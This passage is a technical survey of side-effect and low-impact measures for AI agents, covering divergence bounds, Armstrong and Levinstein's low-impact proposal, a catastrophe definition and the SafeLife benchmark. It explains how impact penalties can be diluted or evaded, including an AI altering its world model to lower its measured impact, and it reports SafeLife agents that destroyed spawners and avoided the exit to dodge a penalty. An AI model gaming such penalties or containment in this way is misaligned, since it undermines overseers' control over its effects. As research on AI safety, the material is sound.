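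| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Radial | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 4,588 → 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 | 2,617 → 1,487 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

Adding SA-Reg to WocaR-RL or Radial improved the return under attack in all six cases, sometimes enormously, but lowered the return without an attack in four of them. SA-Reg on its own did badly on Walker2d, where the agent's return fell from 6,129 to 401. A penalty on total variation clearly helps, but including one in the objective does not guarantee robustness.

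I would not read too much into small gaps in this table, however.

Each entry is for the agent that held up best under attack out of many training runs. Returns also varied a lot between episodes. For example, RaC-SA's return on Walker2d had a standard deviation of about 1,800 under one type of attack.

None of these agents comes with a useful certificate either. Andam and colleagues note that earlier work left the constants out of training because they were so large that they would outweigh the task. They put the constants back in, but estimate them from observed rewards and rescale the penalty before each update. They used the bound to choose which quantity to penalise, and had to test the agents against attackers to find out whether the penalty worked.

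*Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar bound for changes in appearance, which need not be hostile, such as a different background colour. If the change shifts the agent's action choices by at most $K$ in any state, the distributions over states and actions at step $t$ differ by at most $(t+1)K$, or 1 if that is smaller. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole against a white background only, with a penalty for representing recoloured images differently. It scored consistently well on other colours, while the scores of an agent trained on many colours varied much more.

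### Merging actions that have similar effects

A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, but a program that plans by searching through possible futures can consider only a few at each step, so the full set of actions has to be replaced with a short list. In *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the earth mover's distance to study how much value this loses.

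For each original action, find the action on the short list whose transition distribution is nearest in earth mover's distance. Let $B$ be the largest of these distances over all actions and states. Then the best achievable values with the full set and with the short list differ by at most

$$\frac{L_r+\gamma L_V}{1-\gamma}\,B.$$

$L_V$ is the most the best achievable value can change per unit of distance between states. $L_r$ is the most the immediate reward can change per unit of earth mover's distance between two actions' transition distributions. The proof replaces the best action with its nearest substitute, which reduces immediate reward by at most $L_rB$ and later value by at most $\gamma L_VB$. This can happen at every step, so the total loss is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of these two bounds.

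$L_V$ may contain a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, in which case this bound grows as fast with the horizon as the simulation lemma's. For example, if all states are at distance 1 from each other, the earth mover's distance equals total variation and $L_V$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. At that value, with $L_r=1$, the bound is $B/(1-\gamma)^2$. The bound improves on the simulation lemma's in environments where nearby states have similar values. There it can be useful even when every action leads to a slightly different position, so that the total variation between any two actions' next-state distributions is 1.

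The assumption about rewards needs care when the state omits something that affects the reward. In the vase room, with "moved" at distance 0.1 from "intact", route A is 0.035 from the no-op and 0.05 from route B. If the designer drops route A, the nearest substitute is therefore the no-op, which leaves the robot standing still. The state records only the vase, so the distance doesn't depend on whether the robot crosses the room. If crossing earns a reward of 1 and standing still earns 0, $L_r$ must be at least $1/0.035$, about 29, and the bound allows the whole reward to be lost. Adding the robot's position to the state would fix this.

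Sun and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tasks in which a robot pushes T-, O- or C-shaped objects to a target. They compared two lists of eight action sequences, one chosen to reproduce the objects' movements and the other the demonstrator's actions. The search method and network design were the same for both.

| Success rate (T, O, C) | Similar effects | Similar actions |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, 100 demonstrations | 92%, 100%, 100% | 98%, 71%, 98% |
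| New obstacles | 78%, 97%, 81% | 47%, 59%, 58% |
| Only 10 demonstrations | 89%, 98%, 91% | 68%, 48%, 6% |

On the original task, grouping by effect did much better with the O, made almost no difference with the C and did slightly worse with the T. With new obstacles or little data, it did clearly better with all three objects. A physical robot arm succeeded in all 30 trials after ten minutes of demonstration data per object. These results support comparing actions by their effects, but they don't show how tight the bound is. The training procedure minimises squared errors in predicted movements, not $B$ itself. The abstract describes the loss of value as "tightly bounded", but the proof gives only an upper limit.

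### Why a small distance still permits a rare catastrophe

Suppose a robot behaves exactly like its baseline, except that at each step it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting the building on fire. If the baseline almost never starts fires, the total variation is 0.001 per step. Both routes past the vase score 0.08, which is eighty times as much. Total variation limits how much the probability of a fire can rise, but it does not depend on how bad a fire is.

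The value bounds don't solve this problem by themselves, because they assume rewards between 0 and 1. If the penalty for a fire is 1,000 times the ordinary reward for a step, the limit on the loss becomes about 1,000 times larger. To interpret the bound, someone has to know how large the worst penalty can be.

Discounting can also hide a catastrophe. In Lobel and Parr's two-state example, if the good state turns into the bad one with probability 0.001 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss in value is 0.09 out of 10, or less than 1%, which is close to the simple bound of 0.1. Yet after 5,000 steps the environment is in the bad state with probability 99.3%. The loss is small because, with $\gamma=0.9$, almost all of the value comes from the first few dozen steps. A per-step limit is weaker still if the agent can affect what the limit allows, as with Oberman's adviser, whose influence over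 a person grows with use.

Averaging the distance over visited states can also hide a large change in a rarely visited state. Suppose a new policy matches the old one everywhere except beside an unlocked chemical store, where the old policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time. Even if the new policy does something completely different there, the average total variation is only 0.0001, which a trust region would easily allow.

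The other divergences give different results for the fire. If the baseline never starts one, KL and chi-squared are both infinite. If the baseline starts one with probability one in a billion, KL is only 0.013 nats, less than the 0.084 of route B, while chi-squared is about 1,000. The earth mover's distance depends on how far apart the designer places the states. If "on fire" is at distance 1,000 from the normal state, the earth mover's distance is about 1, far more than for either route. If the designer forgot about fires and put all states within distance 1 of each other, it is at most 0.001.

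One can also require the agent and the baseline to allow exactly the same transitions, and limit the ratio between their probabilities. Pérez (2021), in *Partially Known MDPs*, gives a theorem of this kind. Its bound on the loss, as a fraction of the highest possible value, doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it also covers the average reward over an endless run. The condition on transitions rules out even a tiny chance of a fire that the baseline could never start. However, the limit on the ratios is very strict and tightens exponentially with the number of states. With three states and a permitted loss of 10%, the theorem requires every transition probability to match to within about one part in 16,000.

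## Comparing the world with the AI on and with it off

The vase room has three states, so its designer can write down every outcome. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) tried the same kind of comparison on the whole world. They considered an AI far more capable than any person, with an innocent-sounding goal such as making paperclips or filtering spam. Such an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet. They wanted the AI to reach its goal while leaving the world about as it would have been without the AI.

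### The objective and the switch

They give the AI the objective

$$U=u-\mu R.$$

Here $u$ measures success at the task, and $\mu$ is the weight on the impact penalty $R$. They cap $u$ at a level the AI can easily get close to. Without the cap, the AI could make enough paperclips to outweigh the penalty for a huge impact. Armstrong's earlier blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), used a paperclip maker that gains nothing from any clip after the thousandth.

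The baseline is a world in which the AI never came on. To give that world definite probabilities, Armstrong and Levinstein send the "on" signal down a wire that passes through something unpredictable, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. $R$ measures the difference between the distribution over worlds given $X$ and the distribution given $\neg X$. The chance of $\neg X$ can be as small as the designers like, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is.

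The AI is off in this baseline, rather than on but idle as in a no-op baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein also want the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. Any difference between the two worlds should then come from the AI's decisions and not from people reacting to its existence.

This baseline has an awkward gap, because the designers will probably try again if the signal fails. The "world without the AI" would then contain the AI an hour later, and $R$ could be close to zero whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge the problem and point to separate methods for making an AI disregard later attempts. A page on the website Arbital, *low impact*, describes a similar problem with two AIs that each stand ready to take over the other's task. Each calculates that the world would have been much the same without it, even though together they change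 a great deal.

### Grouping worlds into cells

Every action has physical effects that spread and grow, and just running an AI moves electrons and warms the air. If worlds are described in full physical detail, each one either contains the running AI or doesn't, so each has probability zero under $\neg X$ or under $X$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, even if the AI does nothing.

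Armstrong and Levinstein propose coarse-graining, which means describing the world by a long list of variables and treating two worlds as the same if all the variables match. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these variables, as varied as possible, so that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. Each combination of values is a cell, and the distributions with the AI on and off can overlap when they are defined over cells.

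The designer has to leave out variables tied directly to the AI, such as its own electricity use. The whole county's electricity use can be included if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. Nobody needs to measure the variables, because the AI estimates $R$ itself. The definitions can be imprecise. "Closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange" can mean whatever data arrives on a particular wire, since the same definition applies whether the AI is on or off.

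The first measure they suggest is the largest gap in probability over all cells. With $V_w$ for the values of the variables in world $w$,

$$R=\max_w\big|P(V_w|X)-P(V_w|\neg X)\big|.$$

### Why unpredictable effects should count as small

Suppose an election will be extremely close. On election morning, the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob. Alice wins, so the breakfast changed who governs, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it should still count as low impact because many other trivial events could have swung the same election.

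Under the formula, too, the choice of breakfast is not a serious intervention in the election, provided the AI could not foresee the result. If the AI gives Alice a 50% chance of winning after either apricots or biscuits, the gap is zero. If it knew the voter well enough to predict the vote, and knew that the vote would be decisive, the gap would be close to 1 and the same breakfast would be a serious intervention.

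The measured impact depends on the order of the calculation. Armstrong's post specifies that the AI should estimate each probability and then subtract. Say a hurricane will hit one of ten coasts, all equally likely whether or not the AI comes on, but the AI's activity randomly changes which one. If one compares a single draw from each case, the hurricane hits a different coast 90% of the time, which looks like an enormous impact. But each coast has a 10% chance in both cases, so the difference in probabilities is zero.

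Commenters under the post disagreed about whether this deals with chaos. One predicted that the AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects. Another replied that there would be nothing to cancel. If a hurricane forms whenever an odd number of a million events occur, changing one event leaves the probability of a hurricane at 50%, as long as one of the other events is a fair coin flip.

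The reply seems right about chaos, but it does not cover large effects that the AI can predict. A third commenter imagined an AI that answers a mathematical question and realises that the answer will lead to a new energy technology. The AI might not expect any answer, or even any refusal, to leave the world unaffected.

The Arbital page raises a different worry, which is that releasing poison might count as acceptable if the AI doesn't know who will get hurt. A variable that counts poisonings would handle this case, because the AI can predict that the total will rise even if it can't predict who the victims will be. It would be harder to handle an AI that knows too little toxicology to expect any victims.

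### A penalty that shrinks as the description gets finer

A more basic flaw of the largest-gap measure is that it can shrink when we add variables the AI does not affect. Suppose the only variable is whether the Moon exists, and the AI is certain to destroy it. The largest gap is 1, as it should be. Now add ten variables that behave like independent fair coins and that the AI does not affect. With the AI off, the world is in one of 1,024 equally likely cells with a Moon, and with the AI on, it is in one of 1,024 equally likely cells without one. The largest gap is now only 1/1,024. In general, if the AI moves the world from $N$ equally likely cells to $N$ others, the largest gap is $1/N$ and the total variation is 1.

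| Coin-like variables added | Largest gap | Square root of summed squared gaps | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.000000001 | 0.00004 | 1 |

With this formula, each unpredictable variable lowers the penalty for destroying the Moon. Armstrong and Levinstein expected extra variables to make harmful loopholes harder to find, because the AI would have to satisfy all the constraints at once. They wanted billions of variables, but thirty already reduce the penalty to one part in a billion. Increasing $\mu$ does little to fix this, since it would have to double with every coin.

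They also suggest that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. The usual ones are the $\ell_p$ norms, which raise each gap to the power $p$, add them up and take the $p$-th root. The maximum is the limit of very large $p$, and the table's third column is $p=2$. These norms fail for every $p$ above 1. Waggoner (2014), in *$\ell_p$ Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions*, proves that two distributions are at most $2\epsilon$ apart if no cell has a probability above $\epsilon^{p/(p-1)}$, even if they share no cells. Only $p=1$, which is twice the total variation, doesn't have this problem. Armstrong's earlier proposal, in a 2012 post, added up the gaps over all cells, so it didn't have this problem either.

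Total variation fixes the problem in the Moon example, and by the data-processing inequality extra detail can never lower it. But it can overstate the AI's effect. Suppose that merely running the AI shifts the probability of "yes" for each of a million independent yes/no variables from 50% to 50.1%. Nobody would notice, yet the total variation is 0.68. With a billion such variables, it is almost exactly 1.

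A high maximum penalty is harmless if the AI has an option that avoids it. If $u$ runs from 0 to 1, $\mu$ is 100 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, the AI will never choose an action with $R$ above 0.01. The danger comes when even doing nothing puts $R$ near 1, because every action then incurs about the same penalty and the AI behaves as if there were none. The Arbital page warns that this could start suddenly, when a more capable AI realises that all its actions affect everything.

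One could also compare the variables one at a time and take the largest total variation for any single variable. That gives 1 for the Moon and 0.001 for the million small shifts, which seems about right. This measure also fits Armstrong and Levinstein's drawing of the variables as a box that the AI has to stay inside. It would miss changes in how variables depend on each other, such as two coins that used to be independent and now always match.

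*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, restates the proposal in another way. Its penalty is the average of the largest change in any variable between the actual state and the baseline state. Adding coins doesn't dilute this penalty, but if the two states are separate random draws, at least one of ten fair coins will differ 99.9% of the time. An AI that does nothing would then get almost the maximum penalty, which is the same problem as in the hurricane example.

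### Judging impact by goals or by evidence

Armstrong and Levinstein's next measure avoids cells. It takes a large collection $\mathcal U$ of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds, and asks how much the news that the AI is on changes any of their expected scores:

$$R=\max_{u'\in\mathcal U,\;S\subset\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E(u'|S,X)-\mathbb E(u'|S,\neg X)\big|.$$

$S$ is a set of other facts about the world, drawn from a large collection $\mathcal F$. Trying many such sets prevents an average over all circumstances from masking a large effect that occurs in only some of them.

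If we leave the facts aside, this formula has two familiar special cases. If $\mathcal U$ contains every function with values between 0 and 1, $R$ is exactly the total variation. If it contains only functions that differ by at most $d$ between states at distance $d$, $R$ is the earth mover's distance. The choice of functions therefore determines which changes matter. A single function that equals 1 for worlds with a Moon and 0 for the rest is enough to give a penalty of 1 for destroying the Moon, however many coins there are.

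Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI itself could choose the functions, picking a class likely to contain what people actually value, with a variety of others added in case of gaps. They exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on. Choosing functions this way brings back, in rough form, the human values that the proposal was meant to avoid specifying.

Naiff and Goel argue that every measure needs them. They imagine an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth, so that the planets' orbits shift noticeably within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

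Armstrong and Levinstein introduce the detectability measure with the example of a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains. If nobody today could tell whether this person existed, they say, the person probably had very little impact. For an AI, they imagine an ideal observer examining the world perhaps fifty years later. An observer with all the physical data could probably always tell that the AI had been on. So they give the observer a random fraction $\rho$ of the data, and define $R$ as the smallest fraction at which the expected ratio between the data's probabilities under $X$ and $\neg X$, in either direction, exceeds 10.

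As printed, this has the wrong sign for a penalty, because $R$ grows as the AI gets harder to detect, so subtracting it would reward conspicuous behaviour. Something like $1-\rho$ would fix that. The measure improves on total variation in one respect, because it can still rank two AIs when full data would expose both with certainty. But an act that is hard to detect can still be harmful, since the murder of that forgotten Londoner, for example, would also have left no trace today.

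They also consider comparing only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variances and peaks, since a powerful AI would presumably make the future more concentrated. But they admit that an AI might produce a distribution with the right shape over very different worlds. They rule out KL because it is infinite here, and leave open whether a bounded Bregman divergence, from another family of measures, would do better. The sum of squared gaps belongs to that family, but it is $2/N$ in the Moon example, so it would fail there too.

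### Getting useful work out of a low-impact AI

An AI that changes nothing is safe but useless. Armstrong and Levinstein don't trust the obvious remedy, which is to start with a very large $\mu$, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. The designers might take a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. There may not even be a safe range, because news that the AI had done something could itself affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

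An alternative is to exempt the effects that people want. Suppose the AI's only intended output is a message $O$. The designers compare $P(V_w|X,O)$ with $P(V_w|\neg X,O)$, so the message is the same on both sides. This only makes sense if the message is possible without the AI, so a backup device sends a random one under $\neg X$. The AI is still penalized for escaping from its box, but not for what the message says, so the message could be as dangerous as it would be without the penalty.

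A safer version of the penalty exempts one result. For example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, with a random pick as the backup, and the designers announce that the advice was good if the chosen stock beats all the others. The announcement has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the AI and might be close to certain with a good one. The penalty would normally count this difference of almost 1. But if it compares only worlds in which the announcement occurs, the AI can make the announcement more likely without being penalized. It is still penalized if the rest of the world differs from how it would have been had a random pick happened to win.

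One of Armstrong and Levinstein's schemes uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each calculates one of the two coordinates the laser needs. Each AI's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so giving the correct answer has little impact. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. This works only while neither can observe the other. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to act as if the other were off even while looking at it, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

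One open problem is that the AI calculates $R$ with its own model of the world, so changing the model could lower the penalty without lowering the impact. Another is that many low-impact AIs could add up to a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein propose patching this by making each AI indifferent to the others, but they concede that patching stops when people run out of objections rather than when the idea is safe. The Arbital page says critics had "mostly shot down" Armstrong's early suggestions, though it still describes them as progress.

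### Low impact, low side effects and the 2023 review

Later work, including that of Krakovna and colleagues, aims at low side effects, which is slightly different from low impact. Suppose the average temperature on Venus rises by one degree while an AI is looking for a cure for cancer. Someone worried about side effects would hardly mind, because a cure for cancer matters far more than the weather on Venus. From a low-impact point of view, though, the warming is an emergency, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm another planet, so the containment has failed. The variables on a low-impact list are there to detect such failures, and don't have to matter to anyone in themselves.

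The baselines can differ as well. A low-impact AI can get close to its baseline by doing nothing. A designer who wants cancer cured without side effects might choose as the baseline a world with no cancer and everything else unharmed, which the AI may never reach. The AI then has to choose among outcomes that fall short in different ways, and people may hate the one it picks.

Naiff and Goel divide the problem into three parts: the baseline, the measure of impact, and the AI's model of the world. They found little research on the third. An AI has a reason to deceive itself about its impact, and as it learns, its concept of impact could drift from what people mean by the word.

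They are more hopeful about learning from people what counts as impact. They write that Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. When people disagree, a cautious designer can count an action as impactful if anyone thinks it is. Errors also matter less than they do in learning values, because the measure has to be accurate only for actions small enough for the AI to consider.

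### Comparing values instead of distributions

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also start from a world without the agent. They add to the Markov decision process a no-agent transition matrix, $P_\emptyset$, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent isn't deployed. They compare the value of the resulting futures rather than the distributions, and they measure value by what the designer really wants, even if nobody has managed to write that down.

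The baseline value $V^\emptyset$ is the expected discounted reward without the agent. Anything below it is a loss, but a robot that breaks a vase causes a loss and not a catastrophe, so they need a second reference point. This is the orthogonal value $V^\perp$, the value of a future that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, its states come from the distribution with the shortest computer program, chosen independently of the reward. A performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

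$$V\le \eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\emptyset,$$

so $\eta=0$ means no better than having no agent, and $\eta=1$ means that all the benefit of human preferences shaping the world is gone. The definition makes sense only if $V^\emptyset$ is the larger of the two.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this middle point with the game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. A world of randomly chosen blocks takes only twelve symbols of Python to describe and almost certainly contains no city. It is still much better than the worst case, which for a designer with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. They want the middle point because the usual fear is of an AI that is indifferent to people's wishes, not one that tries to frustrate them. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, based on the related idea that the present state of the world may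 already reflect what people want.

In a small example, the state is a position on a 48-by-48 grid with one desirable spot and one undesirable spot. Without the agent, human activity tends to move the state towards the desirable spot. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the starting position already being good, and about 3.7 comes from people continuing to improve it.

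The example also shows that a no-op can differ greatly from having no agent. Once the agent is deployed, its actions move the state, and one of those actions is "stay". An agent that always stays put earns only 4.1, because nobody else improves the position. By the definition, this agent is 0.47-catastrophic, although it would have no impact if measured against the no-op.

Comparing values distinguishes help from harm, and a small loss from a huge one. An AI that cured cancer would greatly change the distribution over futures and still score above the baseline. But the comparison requires knowing the true reward function. If a designer could write that function down, the AI could maximise it and would need no impact penalty. Marklund and colleagues therefore use their baseline to judge performance, while the side-effects literature uses one to restrain the agent. *Consequentialist Objectives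 and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three researchers, used an earlier version of the definition to prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect goal leads to catastrophe, while random behaviour stays safe.

Comparing distributions requires no reward function, although choosing the variables involves some judgment about what matters. Limiting the difference between the distributions can also limit the loss of value. On the grid, rewards lie between −1 and 1, so total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10. The baseline value is 7.8, and losing half of it, or 3.9 out of a range of 20, requires a total variation of at least 0.195 between the trajectories with and without the agent. An agent that stays below 0.195 therefore can't be 0.5-catastrophic, whatever the designer's preferences are. It also can't do much good, because the same limit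 caps how far it can raise the value above the baseline.

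## SafeLife: scoring side effects by earth mover's distance

Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison remained theoretical because nobody can run the real world twice, but researchers can run a simulated world as often as they like. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), from the non-profit Partnership on AI, introduces a simulated world that tests whether an agent can complete a task without damaging things that its reward doesn't cover.

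### The game

SafeLife takes place on a grid whose edges wrap around, and its cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell is alive or dead, and the whole grid updates at once. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A live cell dies if it has fewer than two live neighbours or more than three. All other cells stay as they are.

Under these rules, it is hard to judge an action's effect by its size. A two-by-two block of live cells is stable, and if it loses one cell, that cell grows back at the next step. But adding a live cell directly beside the block kills the whole pattern in four steps.

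The agent can move, do nothing, or create or destroy a neighbouring cell. It also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can disturb a changing pattern just by standing nearby. In "append" levels it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal area. In "prune" levels it earns a point for each red cell it removes, and in navigation levels it only has to reach the exit.

The levels also contain green and yellow cells, which earn the agent nothing. Green cells form fragile patterns that stay still or oscillate, and an oscillator tends to collapse or turn chaotic if the agent walks through it. Yellow cells come from spawners, which create new live cells at random around themselves, so new cells soon fill any path the agent makes through a yellow region. A safe agent should therefore go through the yellow cells, but the green ones are usually easier to cross.

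### Comparing two distributions

Wainwright and Eckersley follow Krakovna and colleagues in separating the baseline from the deviation measure, and choose an inaction baseline. On a board without spawners, this baseline is a single state. With a spawner, two runs of the same level end in different boards even if the agent does nothing. If the benchmark compared the agent's final board with the final board from one such run, an agent that did nothing would get a bad score for yellow cells that happened to land elsewhere.

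The score therefore compares two distributions of boards:

1. The agent plays until the episode ends, at step $t$.
2. A copy of the starting board runs for $t$ steps without the agent's interference.
3. Both boards run on, and the benchmark samples 1,000 later states from each.
4. For each cell type and location, it computes the share of the 1,000 states in which that location holds that type. This share is the density.
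5. It takes the earth mover's distance between the two density maps.

The density of cell type $\alpha$ at location $x$ is

$$\rho_\alpha(x)=\frac{1}{1000}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}[s(x)=\alpha].$$

Moving one unit of density from one location to another adds $\tanh(\|\Delta x\|_1/5)$ to the earth mover's distance, where $\|\Delta x\|_1$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between them. A move of one step adds 0.20, three steps add 0.54 and ten add 0.96, and the amount never exceeds 1. If one map contains more density than the other, each unit of the surplus must be added or removed, which increases the earth mover's distance by 1.

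In SafeLife, the "earth" is the average amount of life on each square, rather than probability over whole states as in the vase room. The benchmark never compares whole boards with each other.

In a simplified example where lone cells survive, a board has ten green cells. The agent moves one cell two squares to the right and destroys another on the far side of the board. The moved cell adds $\tanh(2/5)=0.38$ to the side effect score and the destroyed cell adds 1, for a total of 1.38. If the second cell had still appeared in half of the 1,000 later states, it would have added 0.5. Shifting a real two-by-two block by one square adds 0.76, and destroying it adds 4.

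Dividing the distance by the total density of that cell type in the baseline makes levels of different sizes comparable, and gives 0.138 for the ten cells. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example with seven green cells. The agent places one cell beside a stable structure of four, the structure dies, and the score is 4/7. The score can rise above 1 if the agent's actions cause extra green cells to grow, because the measure also counts new life as a deviation.

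Wainwright and Eckersley call the measure "somewhat ad hoc", but it handles random growth well. The yellow cells differ from run to run, but their average density hardly changes, so they mostly cancel out. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same idea of having their AI estimate each probability first and subtract afterwards.

Averaging also discards information. If the agent knocks an oscillator out of step, the densities stay the same, so the side effect score is zero. That seems harmless, but the score is also zero if two cells that used to flicker together now alternate. The score doesn't depend on which cell is which, either. If the agent destroys a green cell and a new one appears three squares away, the score is 0.54 instead of 1, although in a real setting the replacement might be worthless.

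### The ergodicity assumption

The benchmark takes its 1,000 states from one run, which requires much less computation than simulating 1,000 separate runs. This works if the environment is roughly ergodic, meaning that one long run visits states in the same proportions as you would find across many separate runs at a single moment.

The vase room would fail this test. If the robot stands still for one step, there is a 2% chance that the cat breaks the vase. But a broken vase stays broken, so it would be broken in about 95% of states sampled from the next 1,000 steps.

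In SafeLife, patterns left alone become still, oscillate, or keep changing on a timescale far shorter than 1,000 steps. The small board also limits rare structures that travel and leave debris behind. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore consider the assumption easily satisfied. It could still fail on a level where stray yellow growth destroys a green pattern in some runs but not others, because a single run would show only one of those outcomes.

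### Sampling error

Even in a perfectly ergodic world, the benchmark compares samples, and two samples from the same distribution almost always differ. For example, two sets of 100 fair coin flips differ in their share of heads by about 0.056 on average, although the true distance is zero. Since a distance can't be negative, these errors don't average out over repeated tests, and estimates come out too high when the two distributions are close.

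Taking more samples reduces the error, at a rate that depends on the space. Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, prove that the earth mover's distance between independent samples of the same distribution on finitely many points shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the sample size. In a continuous $d$-dimensional space, the rate can be as slow as $n^{-1/d}$, which *Convergence Rates for Empirical Measures of Markov Chains* (2021) calls "extremely slow" when $d$ is large. At that rate, halving the error in ten dimensions would take about a thousand times as many samples.

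Comparing whole SafeLife boards this way would not work, because a level with spawners has so many possible boards that two runs of 1,000 states might have none in common. Total variation and KL divergence would then be at their maximum even if the agent had done nothing. A density map of a 26-by-26 board, by contrast, has only 676 entries per cell type, and all 1,000 states contribute to each entry.

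Some noise remains on boards with spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley report that the distance between two runs with no agent is roughly 10% of the average number of random cells, whereas without spawners the maps are identical and the distance is exactly zero. On a board with 40 yellow cells, an agent that does nothing would therefore score about 4, the same as for destroying a green block. The noise falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so reducing it to 1% would take 100,000 states per run.

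The floor is probably this high partly because consecutive boards resemble each other. If the 1,000 states were independent and each square in the random region were alive a fifth of the time, the noise would be under 4%. In *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, Fournier and Guillin (2013) extend their error bounds to Markov chains, where each state depends on the one before.

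A simple partial remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. *Bounds on Wasserstein distances between continuous distributions using independent samples* (Papp and Sherlock, 2022) studies this for the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, subtracting the estimated distance between two samples of one distribution from the estimated distance between the two distributions. On average the result is exactly right if the distributions are equal or differ only by a shift. Otherwise it can be too high or too low, depending on which distribution is more spread out. For SafeLife, this would mean running the world without the agent twice. Wainwright and Eckersley report the noise floor but do not subtract it, so a yellow score near 0.1 is no evidence that the agent affected the yellow cells.

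### What the baseline agents did

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The first agents learned only from the task reward. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they stopped acting aimlessly and focused on their goals. After that, the agents kept getting better at the task, but their side effects didn't fall any further.

The project's own *SafeLife* page on PyPI describes what these agents learned. The building agent put stable blocks on the goal squares and cleared away any green pattern in the way. The pruning agent found that the easiest way to remove red cells was to disrupt everything.

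Other agents also lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state, and regained it if they restored the cell. The table gives averages over 100 fixed levels, each played ten times. Side-effect scores are normalised so that 1 corresponds roughly to destroying every cell of that colour.

| Level type | Penalty per cell | Share of task done | Steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
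|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | – |
| Prune, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Append, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Prune, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
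| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On boards without spawners, the penalty works roughly as hoped. In the pruning task, a penalty of 1 reduces green side effects by almost a third with little loss of performance, though the agent takes twice as long. These boards are the best case for a starting-state baseline because nothing on them changes unless the agent changes it.

The penalty failed badly on the spawner levels, where setting it to 0.5 raised the pruning agent's yellow side effects from 0.09, which is just noise, to 0.91. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state, so the agent destroyed the spawners before turning to the red cells. It also avoided the exit, because the next level would have brought more penalties. Amodei and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that such an agent would resist natural changes.

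The agent destroyed nearly all the yellow life on the board while its green score improved slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23, so the green score alone would not have shown the damage. The agent in the bottom row did only 1% of its task, so its green score of 0.01 is weak evidence that it is safe.

Results were worst on the navigation task. Without a penalty, agents reached the exit in 64% of episodes, with a green side-effect score of 0.62. A penalty of just 0.1 cut the success rate to 6.7% without reducing the green score, which was 0.65.

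### Why the score stays out of training

Wainwright and Eckersley reserve the score for testing and rule out training an agent with a penalty for disturbing green cells. Such an agent would easily do well on the benchmark, but its result would show nothing about how it treats everything else. Any penalty used in training has to treat all colours alike, so the agent has to learn for itself that green patterns are harder to restore than yellow ones.

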